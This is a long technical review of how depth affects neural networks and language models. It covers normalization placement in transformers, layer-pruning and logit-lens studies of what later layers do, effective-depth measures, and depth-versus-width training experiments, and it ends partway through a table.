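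Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, asked whether very deep networks would perform better if their parameters went into wider layers instead of more layers. Their network with 16 layers, each eight times as wide as in the original design, had 11.0 million parameters and a CIFAR-10 error of 4.27%. A thin residual network with 1,001 layers and 10.2 million parameters had an error of 4.92%, or 4.64% when trained with smaller batches. Another wide network, with 40 layers, roughly matched the thin network's accuracy and trained eight times faster, because graphics chips can process a wide layer in parallel but have to compute the layers one after another.

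Zagoruyko and Komodakis concluded that the power of residual networks comes mainly from the residual blocks, with depth supplementary. That is fair for thousand-layer networks on CIFAR-10, but depth still mattered in much shallower ones. At ten times the original width, going from 16 to 28 layers cut the error from 4.56% to 4.17%. At eight times the original width, a 40-layer network did worse than a 22-layer one, although this may again have been overfitting. Their best CIFAR-10 result, 3.8%, came from a 40-layer wide network trained with dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off units.

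### Normalization in transformers

Most of these experiments are about a decade old and used small images. The main dispute about training deep networks is now over where to put the normalization in transformers.

The original transformer used Post-LN, which normalizes after adding a layer's output to its input. *SpanNorm* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this makes deep models hard to train. Suppose each normalization divides the gradient by 1.05. A Post-LN layer normalizes twice, once after attention (which brings in information from other tokens) and once after the feed-forward part, so over 128 layers the gradient shrinks by a factor of 1.05²⁵⁶, or about 266,000. In practice, Post-LN models often fail to train beyond a few dozen layers.

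Pre-LN leaves the residual stream unnormalized, so gradients can flow back through it without passing through layer normalization. Pre-LN made models with dozens of layers trainable and became the standard for large language models.

### The curse of depth

In a Pre-LN model, the residual stream grows as more layers add to it, because nothing rescales it. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song et al., 2025) argues that this growth is why later layers contribute so little.

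The simplest case, which *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works through, assumes that every layer's update has length 1 and that the updates are uncorrelated. In a space with thousands of dimensions, uncorrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem applies and the squared lengths add up. After l updates the stream has a length of about √l, which means that the next update is only 1/√l as long as the stream it joins:

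| Updates so far (l) | Length of the stream | Next update relative to the stream | Change in the stream's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 45° |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 27° |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 14° |
| 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 7° |

By the 65th update, a layer's output is close to its input. The layer's contribution to the gradient shrinks at the same rate, because normalization divides by the size of the stream.

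In this case, returns diminish but have no limit. In a 64-layer model, the first 32 updates add up to a length of √32, or about 5.7. The last 32 add up to the same length, so the second half of the model changes the stream as much as the first half.

Later layers become nearly useless only if the stream grows faster than √l, and training might cause this. Training can compensate for a large stream by giving later layers larger outputs, and *Learning in Compact Spaces* reports that outputs grow with depth. But larger outputs make the stream grow faster, so the layers after them need even larger outputs.

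Sun and colleagues prove that the stream's variance, which in the simple case is proportional to the square of its length, grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If it grows exponentially, later layers must approach the identity map. But if it grows linearly, as in the table, the theorem's bound on the gradient keeps rising with depth, so the theorem shows only that the problem can occur. It also assumes that the weights are independent of the values in the stream, which training doesn't guarantee.

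They tested this more directly by training two language models with 130 million parameters that differed only in their normalization. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any layer after the first did little harm. In the Post-LN model, removing early layers did little harm, but removing later ones did more. This is good evidence that normalization affects how much each layer contributes, at least in small models.

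Although later layers mattered more in the Post-LN model of that size, it didn't predict text any better than the Pre-LN model. Its perplexity (e raised to the loss, so lower is better) was 26.95, compared with 26.73 for Pre-LN.

### How many layers count as effective

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained Pre-LN models of the same width with 12 to 32 layers. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it with its best linear approximation, which can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, raised the model's loss by more than 10%.

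| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 900 million | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 13.47 |

Increasing the depth from 12 to 32 layers therefore added six effective layers. Muhtar and colleagues report in their text that the effective share was 0.75 at 12 layers and 0.53 at 32, but the counts in their table give 1.00 and 0.56. The share falls in both versions, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

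The 10% threshold is also very demanding. A perplexity of 13.47 corresponds to a loss of 2.60 nats, so a layer has to contribute about 0.26 nats to count as effective. Going from 12 layers to 32 gains only 0.018 nats in total, so a layer can contribute more than that and still fall far short of the threshold. The 32-layer model also has two and a half times as many parameters as the 12-layer one, so the table doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of size. Still, perplexity was falling at 32 layers, even though 14 of them counted as ineffective.

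Muhtar and colleagues found that several kinds of sparsity, meaning fewer active connections, slow the growth of the stream. Longer training texts, for example, slow it by concentrating attention on a small share of the tokens. Combining several of these measures raised a 32-layer model's accuracy on downstream tests by 4.6 percentage points.

### Changing the normalization

Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l. It lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71 in a model with 1 billion parameters, and training loss from 2.69 to 2.50 in one with 7 billion. In a model with 130 million parameters, the variance in the last layer reached about 175 without the scaling and about 25 with it.

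LayerNorm Scaling may well lower perplexity, but it is less clear that it does so by getting more out of the later layers. In the simple case above, shrinking a layer's input would also shrink its update. If the two shrank in proportion, the 65th update would be about 6% of the stream's length, compared with 12.5% without the scaling. Any benefit to later layers must therefore come from how training responds to the scaling. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested for this benefit with three measures of how models use their layers and found no discernible improvement. If anything, LayerNorm Scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers. Models that started with few layers and gained more during training did make more use of their depth.

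Others have returned to Post-LN and tried to stabilize it. DeepNorm, the method used in DeepNet, scales up the residual stream before each normalization so that a single layer changes it less. Its developers used it to train transformers with a thousand layers. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) introduces KEEL, which replaces the simple addition with a connection modelled on highway networks, an older design in which learned gates control how much of a layer's input and output to pass on. KEEL's developers report larger gains from depth than with Pre-LN, and stable training at more than 1,000 sub-layers, which is more than 500 layers as counted here because a standard transformer layer has two sub-layers. Wang and colleagues' SpanNorm removes one of the two normalizations from the gradient's main path, and they report stable training of a 128-layer model with 6.5 billion parameters. At 5 billion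 parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 11.8 with SpanNorm and 12.5 with Pre-LN.

Some developers of large models already use a modified normalization. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a large language model that normalizes each sub-layer's output as well as its input, with a starting scale that is smaller for deeper models. Other proposals, such as hyper-connections and attention residuals, change the residual connection.

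Published comparisons of these methods disagree. In Sun and colleagues' tests, DeepNorm failed completely at 350 million and 1 billion parameters, with perplexities above 1,300. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares methods at up to 512 layers. In its tests, DeepNet was the only existing method that improved at every depth, while LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers and ordinary Post-LN failed at 192 layers and above. Part of the disagreement may come from how the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was chosen. Sun and colleagues used the same rate for every method at a given model size, while *LayerRoPE* includes a search for the best rate for each method at each depth.

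*LayerRoPE* also promotes its own method, which widens the residual stream and had the lowest loss at every depth, but its results for standard Pre-LN are still informative. Pre-LN models improved up to 256 layers but were worse at 512, which is a depth plateau in the strict sense. DeepNet was still improving at 512 layers in the same tests, so the plateau at 256 comes from how Pre-LN models train, not from a general limit on depth.

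## What the later layers of trained language models do

Removing or altering layers in a trained model can reveal what the extra layers of a deeper model contribute, whereas a training curve shows only whether the deeper model predicts text better. These experiments require access to the model's internals, so outside researchers use models whose developers have published the weights.

### Removing layers

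The simplest experiment deletes one layer and connects its neighbours directly. Veit and colleagues found that this did little harm to residual image networks. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported the same for a transformer, where deleting any layer except the first hardly raised perplexity.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. On a million tokens of ordinary text, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, except that deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers of the Pythia models. In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. The middle layers evidently don't form a strict chain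 in which each layer depends mainly on the output of the one just below it, since swapping them should then have done serious damage.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed many layers at once from models with 32 to 80 layers. For each block of n consecutive layers, they measured the angle between the residual stream entering the block and the stream leaving it. They cut out the block with the smallest angle, then repaired the join with a small amount of further training on web text. The main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, on which guessing scores 25%. Scores stayed almost flat as the researchers removed more layers, and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing:

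| Model family | Share of layers removed when MMLU collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen | 20% |

A critical depth is a layer count at which performance changes abruptly, and here performance drops. The loss on web text had no such threshold. After the repair, it rose slowly and steadily with the share of layers removed, so the removed layers had been doing something that MMLU doesn't measure.

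The contrast is sharper in the results of Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*. They scored each layer by how much it changes the direction of the residual stream, deleted the lowest-scoring ones and did no retraining. Taking nine of the 32 layers out of Llama 2 7B had very different effects on different tests:

| Test | All 32 layers | 23 layers |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 71.6 | 74.7 |
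| MMLU | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation) | 71.3 | 53.0 |
| XSum (writing a summary) | 19.4 | 0.7 |

In a compressed version of the same model, removing nine layers left the MMLU score at 43% but raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8. A model can therefore become much worse at predicting text while scoring the same on a multiple-choice exam. Larger models were less affected. Removing ten of Llama 2 13B's 40 layers lowered its summarization score only from 23.5 to 17.6. Its MMLU score fell from 55.0 to 54.7 according to the results table of Men and colleagues, although their introduction gives the second figure as 52.2.

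### Why mathematics suffers

Gromov and colleagues also tested the pruned Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores fell as soon as they removed any layers. They suggested that the deeper layers might carry out reasoning, or that a model might need them whenever it has to write many tokens before answering. To distinguish between these explanations, they had the pruned model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Its score again stayed flat over a range of removals, so they favoured the first explanation.

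That evidence is suggestive but limited. The full model scored only about 43% on MMLU with written reasoning, compared with 69% without it, so its score had less room to fall. Scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense with no arithmetic, also fell with the first removal. The summarization task, on which performance collapsed, involved no mathematics either.

Men and colleagues suspected that errors accumulate in longer answers. If an answer needs 100 correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time succeeds in 90% of cases, but at 99% per token it succeeds in only 37%. A small loss of accuracy per token could therefore ruin a worked solution but barely affect a multiple-choice answer, which takes one token. Such errors may affect MMLU with written reasoning less than GSM8K, because a mistake in the reasoning need not change which option the model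 picks.

*Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports zero accuracy on GSM8K and on a programming test after deleting layers from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B or inserting extra ones. Inserting a layer removes nothing, so disruption alone can cause a zero score, and a zero score after deletion doesn't prove that the deleted layers did the reasoning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) similarly criticises earlier studies for blaming the loss of "reasoning" layers without showing how removal changes a model's behaviour.

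The broader pattern also appears outside these experiments. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) compared pruning across many tasks and found that shallow layers matter most for retrieval and for scoring how likely text is, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generation. The results depended heavily on the metric and the model. According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that the layers that appear redundant in Llama and Qwen models change substantially depending on the objective used to measure redundancy.

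### Inside Llama 3.1 70B

Removing later layers shows that they matter for mathematics, but it doesn't show whether they build new results on earlier ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tried to find out by tracking what happens inside the model. They mostly used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and mostly tested it on ten GSM8K problems.

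They first measured the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream. It was fairly constant through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and grew again only in the last few layers. In Pre-LN models, growth of the stream alone would make later updates relatively smaller only gradually. The drop was steepest in the attention part of each layer. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. In the models it examined, attention heads that mostly attend to the start-of-text marker, which carries little information, cluster in the deeper layers, and removing them reduces accuracy only slightly.

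The updates changed direction at the same point. In most of the first half, they tended to point against the existing stream, which suggests that layers were erasing or replacing features. From the middle onwards, they tended to point along it, strengthening what was already there.

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the update of each later layer:

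relative change = ‖u − ū‖ / ‖u‖

Here u is the later layer's normal update, ū is its update when an earlier layer is skipped, and ‖ ‖ means length. If layer 60 normally adds a vector of length 10, and skipping layer 30 changes it by a vector of length 4, the relative change is 0.4. They took the largest change over all tokens and prompts so that a layer needed only occasionally would still register.

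Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected the layers after it, much more than skipping one in the second half did. But skipping a layer in either half had about the same effect on the model's predictions for the current token. So the later layers matter, but they seem to make their corrections largely independently of one another.

By contrast, skipping a layer in the second half of the model made almost no difference to future tokens, except for a few layers near the top. To see which layers produce results that later tokens use through attention, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect only after that position.

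Some decline is built into this test. The last layer's output at one token cannot reach any later token, because no layer remains to use it, and a layer near the top has few layers above it. This explains a gradual fall towards the top of the model, but not a steep fall in the middle, where 40 layers remain.

### Reading a prediction halfway through

A transformer turns the final residual stream into a prediction by rescaling it and multiplying it by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same two operations to the residual stream from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing.

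In Llama 3.1 70B, predictions read this way stay far from the final one through the first half of the layers. They begin to approach it near the middle, around where the updates shrink and change direction. Csordás and colleagues measured this by the distance between each layer's probability distribution and the final one, and by how many of the five most likely tokens the two shared. They concluded that the second half refines the prediction for the current token and computes little that the model reuses.

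Lad and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in smaller models. They found that neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens appear around the middle layers and are most common about 85% of the way through. In the final layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber them. Deleting one layer in this region may do little harm because many neurons contribute to the same prediction.

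"Refining" can still involve substantial changes. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers favour very common words as statistical guesses, and that later layers replace most of them with words that fit the context. Predictions settle earlier for function words such as "the" than for content words, recalled facts and answers that need reasoning. The logit lens can also miss information that is in the stream but not yet in a form the output matrix can decode, so an early layer may hold more of the answer than the lens shows.

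### Do harder problems use more layers?

A model that calculates (4 + 3) × 2 step by step, without writing out the intermediate result, has to add 4 and 3 in one layer and multiply the sum by 2 in a later one. If models work this way, longer calculations should use later layers.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether a model carries out the steps of a calculation in successive layers. They erased one token's information at a chosen layer by replacing its residual stream with an average taken from other text. If the model needed a number only for the last step of a sum, erasing that number at a fairly late layer should still change the answer. In arithmetic examples with Llama 3.1 8B, however, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the model and then stopped mattering at about the same layer.

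They also calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

d = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + L·e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)

A layer's importance is how much skipping it affects future tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. Four layers with importance 4, 3, 2 and 1 have a score of 2, and reversing the importances raises it to 3. Researchers compared scores across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of complex mathematics problems, and across MQuAKE questions that require chaining different numbers of facts, using 20 examples at each level. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

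This counts against the idea that the models compute harder answers in visibly more sequential steps, but a test of this size could easily miss a small shift. Sanford and colleagues showed that, on the k-hop task, a transformer can double the number of hops it covers with each extra round, so moving from two hops to four may need only about one more layer out of 80. The depth score also averages over positions in the answer, and even a difficult solution contains many easy tokens.

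*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled test. The models read short family stories and had to name the relation between two people. If Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, inferring that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter takes two hops. The stories required up to ten hops, with 100 examples for each number of hops. Every answer was a single token, so the models couldn't write out intermediate steps.

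Most of the smaller models showed little difference between easy and hard stories. In several larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens began to show correct answers several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that models use their depth adaptively.

They also changed one family relation in a story and then restored the original internal state of one token at one layer. If this brings back the original answer, the restored state carries the information that matters at that point. With longer chains, the models began passing information between tokens in earlier layers, and so in general spread this work over more layers. A depth score that rises only when importance moves towards later layers wouldn't detect this change, which may explain part of the disagreement with Csordás and colleagues.

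### Training on mathematics alone

The architecture doesn't seem to prevent models from using later layers for later steps of a calculation. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on generated mathematics problems, and all of them used more depth for later steps. The effect was stronger when the researchers didn't also train the models to predict the questions, which are largely unpredictable. It was stronger still in a design that reuses the same layers. However, they judged this by inspecting four examples and had no automatic measure of how well the layers matched the steps.

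Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic made little difference. Individual examples showed that the change affected mainly the last one or two tokens before the answer, although the overall measurements had at first suggested much deeper computation.

Curth and colleagues got clearer results when they trained GPT-2 and Pythia models further on their family stories. When the training preserved the models' general language ability, they began combining information in earlier layers but didn't reach plausible answers sooner on easy stories. When the training didn't have to preserve that ability, they also reached plausible answers sooner. General text prediction may therefore keep the processing so uniform, since a model has to give a usable prediction at every token, and most tokens need no long calculation. These experiments used small models and narrow tasks, so they don't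 establish that this explanation holds for a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B.

### A stretched version of a shallower model

If extra layers perform new kinds of computation, a deep model should contain states that a shallower one lacks. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map that predicts each number in the 14B model's residual stream as a weighted sum of the numbers in the 1.5B model's, and recorded the prediction error.

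The larger model might first do what the smaller one does and then go further. The small model's 28 layers would then match roughly the first 28 layers of the large one, and the remaining 20 would be hard to predict. Alternatively, the larger model might do the same work in smaller steps. Layers at the same relative position would then match, so layer 7 of the small model would pair with layer 12 of the large one, layer 14 with layer 24, and layer 21 with layer 36.

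The results followed the second pattern. On a grid with one model's layers along each side, the best matches formed a diagonal from corner to corner. This suggests that the deeper model spreads the same sort of computation over more layers, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' conclusion that most layers do similar jobs.

The diagonal is weaker evidence about whether the larger model computes anything new. It shows which layers match best, but even the best match can leave much unexplained. A new feature that takes up a small part of the residual stream would add little to the overall error even if the answer depended on it. Both models also start with tokens and end by predicting the next one, which favours a match between their first layers and between their last layers, whatever happens in the middle. Because training all the maps took 80 GPU-days, the comparison covers only one pair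 of models, and these differ in width as well as depth.

### Model size, reasoning training and task difficulty

Effective depth means how much of a model's layer count does useful sequential work, by a stated measure. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared it across Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They turned the earlier tests into numbers by defining three points:

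- the layer where updates switch from opposing the residual stream to reinforcing it
- the layer where the logit lens's distance from the final prediction drops below half its maximum
- the layer where the lens's five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3

They divided each layer number (plus one, since they count from zero) by the model's total. For the base models, meaning those without instruction training, problems from the AIME high-school mathematics contest gave these results:

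| Model | Layers | Updates switch direction | Lens distance halves | Top-five overlap passes 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 61% | 86% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 61% | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 65% | 90% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 73% | 94% | 95% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share of effective layers stays roughly constant as models grow, so larger models contain more ineffective layers. Their figures only partly support this. The 32B base model has 16 more layers than the 14B one, but the switch in direction also comes 16 layers later on all three test sets, so the number of layers after the switch doesn't increase.

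The logit-lens figures also don't fit well with the claim that models underuse their depth. In the 32B model, the top-five overlap doesn't pass 0.3 until about 95% of the way through the layers. If effective depth ends where the prediction settles, this model uses nearly all of its depth. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, particularly those based on the lens, are somewhat unstable. In one model, the lens distance halves at 7% of the depth on GSM8K, 75% on HellaSwag and 89% on AIME.

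They also examined versions of Qwen 2.5 that had been trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to produce long chains of thought. On AIME, updates switch direction at 65% of the depth in both the 14B base model and its reasoning version, and at 73% in both 32B models. Reasoning training improved performance without an evident change in how the model uses its layers for each token, so the gains most likely come from writing more steps.

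Harder tasks didn't consistently move these points either. In the 14B base model, the switch came at layer 27 on HellaSwag and at layer 30 on both GSM8K and AIME. But these measurements average over all the tokens of an answer, so a few tokens that need more computation would hardly affect them. Curth and colleagues avoided this problem by using one-token answers.

### When a low number doesn't mean unused layers

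A different measure of effective depth gives figures that look far more dramatic. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compared the stream after every pair of layers in sixteen models and combined the similarities into one number:

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

L is the number of layers, ρ(k) is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between states k layers apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. D would equal L if all the states were unrelated and 1 if they were all the same.

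For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, D came out between 1.15 and 2.30. Gahtan and colleagues show that D can stay below 2 even when every layer contributes something entirely new, so these values don't mean that the models use only about two layers' worth of depth. Suppose every layer adds an update of the same size in a completely new direction. Successive states still resemble each other because the stream carries all its earlier contents. With two layers, the similarity is 1/2 and D is 2/(1 + 1/2), or 4/3. With L layers, D is 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 for any L.

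Fifteen of the sixteen models scored about 20–44% below this reference value. Further comparisons showed that the scores were lower largely because updates from different layers resemble one another. This resemblance indicates some redundancy, but much less than the raw number suggests. The same caution applies to pruning methods that measure a layer's importance by how much it changes the direction of the residual stream, because a small change can still affect the answer.

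### Deeper models still score better

Across 132 base models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, deeper models generally performed better. Csordás and colleagues fitted a regression that accounted for the width of the residual stream and feed-forward layers, and depth remained a highly significant predictor of performance. The factors they listed didn't include the amount or quality of training data, so part of the advantage may come from developers training deeper models more thoroughly. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the extra layers are useless. If later layers mostly refine predictions, that refinement may still be useful.

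The small number of prompts also weakens the opposite conclusion. A layer that matters in one problem out of a hundred has about a 90% chance of not mattering in any of ten problems. Taking the maximum effect over all prompts doesn't help if the layer doesn't matter for any of them.

Results from other models suggest that the pattern is common but not universal. Csordás and colleagues found it in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and less strongly in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. Instruction training left it largely unchanged in Llama 3.1 70B. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 protein sequence and structure models from seven families, and found that a subset of layers often did most of the useful computation while the rest made small refinements.

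Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, used all its layers, and the late ones mattered more than the early ones. Its early layers seemed to gather information without building much on each other's results from earlier tokens. At around layer 40, the model began combining information across tokens, and most of the earlier computation became important at once. Its last layers still had little effect on future tokens. Since this model is also a deep Pre-LN transformer, the architecture doesn't inevitably produce a weak second half.

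## Training runs that trade depth against width

Deeper models did better on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but they may also have had better training. Researchers can isolate the effect of depth by training models from scratch with the same number of parameters but different depths and widths.

### Holding the number of parameters fixed

In a standard transformer layer of width d, attention uses four matrices with d² weights each, and the feed-forward part has about 8d² weights. A model with L layers therefore has about

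N ≈ 12 × L × d²

parameters in its layers. With 24 layers and a width of 1,024, that comes to 302 million. To double the depth without changing N, a developer has to divide the width by √2, which gives 48 layers with a width of about 724. A fair test asks whether the extra layers are worth more than the width they cost.

The formula leaves out the two tables that convert tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into predictions at the end. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they add 103 million parameters to the 24-layer model. The tables grow with width but not with depth, so for a fixed total, a deep, narrow model has more parameters left for its layers than a shallow, wide one. This gives depth a slight advantage in small models.

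In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that width and depth had little effect on the loss once model size was controlled for, at least within the range they studied, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) recount in *DepthBench*. Later work qualified this, including a 2021 study by Yi Tay and colleagues, which found that a model's shape could substantially affect its performance after fine-tuning.

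### Separate terms for depth and width

Liu and colleagues' formula for the loss shows what to expect from such a test. The width part shrinks at nearly the same rate as the depth part, with a fitted exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08 compared with 1.2 ± 0.3, while the part for training data shrinks more slowly (0.30 ± 0.01). With the first two exponents rounded to 1, the parts that depend on shape are

b/d + c/L

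where b and c are constants.

If the number of parameters stays the same, a deeper model gains on the second part and loses on the first. Suppose that at 40 layers the width part is 0.20 nats and the depth part is 0.10:

| Layers | Relative width | Width part | Depth part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.41 | 0.141 | 0.200 | 0.341 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 80 | 0.71 | 0.283 | 0.050 | 0.333 |

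The 40-layer model is the best of the three. But 80 layers at the original width would reduce the sum to 0.250, so the extra layers still help. With a fixed number of parameters, loss should therefore fall and then rise as depth increases, and the rise doesn't show that any layer does harm.

With these exponents, the best aspect ratio is the same at every size. If a model has eight times as many parameters, it should be twice as deep and twice as wide, which halves both parts of the loss. The loss that depends on model size then falls in inverse proportion to N^(1/3), close to the exponent of 0.34 reported for the Chinchilla models. Real models only partly follow the rule. In the Chinchilla series, depth grew roughly as width to the power of 0.67, while in the three largest GPT-3 models it grew about in proportion to width.

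The fit looks good, with an average error of 0.4% on both the fitted and the held-out data. It covers 203 training runs, after Liu and colleagues dropped the 40 with the highest losses, most of which were at an early stage of training. The depth exponent is the least certain part. Resampling the runs gave 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, much narrower than the ±0.3 from the main fit. The wider range is safer because depth and width rose together in the Chinchilla series, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The researchers also assumed, without deriving it from theory, that the parts simply add up.

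### Three ways to use layers

Liu and colleagues compared three accounts of what added layers do. In compositional assembly, the layers build the hierarchy of features that Bengio hoped for. In procedural assembly, the layers move the internal state along a smooth path in small steps, and adding layers makes the steps smaller, so they follow the path more closely. In ensemble averaging, the account they favour, similar layers partly cancel one another's errors.

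To tell these apart, the researchers measured the angle between a token's residual stream before and after each layer, using 2 million tokens of web text. In the 24-layer Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned the stream by nearly 90°, and each layer between them turned it by around 26°. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The other 0.4% stopped changing early, and those they checked were the first tokens of documents. If simple inputs needed only the early layers, many more tokens should have stopped changing early. In deeper models, the middle layers turned the stream by smaller angles, roughly in inverse proportion to depth, which suggests that these models divided similar work into smaller pieces.

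Ensemble averaging can also explain why the depth part of the loss shrinks like 1/L, where L is the number of layers. Suppose each of 100 layers contributes an error of 1/100. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and add up to √100/100, or 0.1, rather than the 1 they would reach if they all pointed the same way. The loss near its minimum grows with the square of the error, so the depth part of the loss is 0.01, or 1/100. With 400 layers, the same calculation gives 1/400.

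Liu and colleagues tested this on small networks without attention. They trained "students" with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer "teacher" with random weights. When the teacher's layers had unrelated weights, the students' loss fell with depth as about 1/L. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so that its internal state followed a smooth path, the loss of fully trained students fell roughly as 1/L³. Language models improve at the slower rate, so the researchers concluded that averaging is the likely explanation.

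This is not proof. Students of the smooth teacher also improved at the slower rate when the teacher strongly favoured a few answers, because their training hadn't finished. An exponent near 1 could therefore also result from incomplete training on a smooth path. As further evidence, Liu and colleagues point out that successive updates in language models go in largely unrelated directions, whereas on a smooth path they should line up. But the updates were also far from lined up in students of the smooth teacher. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

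They also allow for a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers have different jobs and averaging happens within each group. In one test, they scrambled the name in "The Space Needle is in downtown", so that Pythia-12B no longer predicted "Seattle", and then restored the model's internal state at one place at a time. Restoring the state at the name brought the answer back at many different layers in an earlier group, and restoring it at "downtown" did so at many layers in a later group. If this pattern is general, a model could have a few levels of abstraction while extra layers only make each level more accurate. But the test used a single sentence, and of the six models tried, only this one predicted the answer well enough to give a usable result.

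### The claim that extra layers do harm

In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) claim that every width has a critical depth beyond which adding layers raises the loss. They attribute this to vanishing gradients in the earliest layers. Their practical formula for the critical depth is 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width, which gives about 15 layers for a width of 512 and 20 for a width of 4,096. For GPT-3, which has 96 layers, the formula gives about 23.

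They trained 30 Pre-LN models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Only one series tests the claim directly, by adding layers beyond the critical depth without changing the width. It uses a width of 512:

| Layers | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77 million | 3.543 |
| 12 | 90 million | 3.473 |
| 16 | 102 million | 3.435 |
| 24 | 127 million | 3.468 |
| 32 | 153 million | 3.441 |

The loss rises by 0.033 from 16 layers to 24, as the theory predicts. It then falls by 0.027 from 24 layers to 32, although the predicted penalty grows with every layer beyond the critical depth. The 32-layer model's loss is only 0.006 higher than the 16-layer model's. These results could equally reflect a plateau with one poor run at 24 layers.

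Repeated runs would help settle this, but Fahim and Karim trained each model once, all with the same random seed. They argue that using the same seed isolates the effect of shape. But a seed can happen to suit one network better than another, and measuring how much the loss varies by chance would take several seeds. Their standard errors reflect how much the loss fluctuated near the end of a single run.

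Using the same learning rate for every shape is another problem. Results with other rates are reported only for 16-layer models, where a third of the usual rate raised the loss by 0.06 and double the usual rate raised it by 0.10. These effects are two to three times as large as the difference in loss between 16 and 24 layers, so a rate that suits 16 layers better than 24 could account for the whole result.

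In the larger experiments, Fahim and Karim kept the number of parameters roughly fixed:

| Size | Layers | Aspect ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12 | 213 | 2.847 |
| 1 billion | 24 | 75 | 2.821 |
| 1 billion | 48 | 27 | 2.839 |
| 1 billion | 64 | 18 | 2.897 |
| 1 billion | 80 | 13 | 2.978 |
| 3 billion | 16 | 240 | 2.553 |
| 3 billion | 24 | 128 | 2.534 |
| 3 billion | 40 | 61 | 2.519 |
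| 3 billion | 56 | 39 | 2.585 |
| 3 billion | 72 | 25 | 2.681 |

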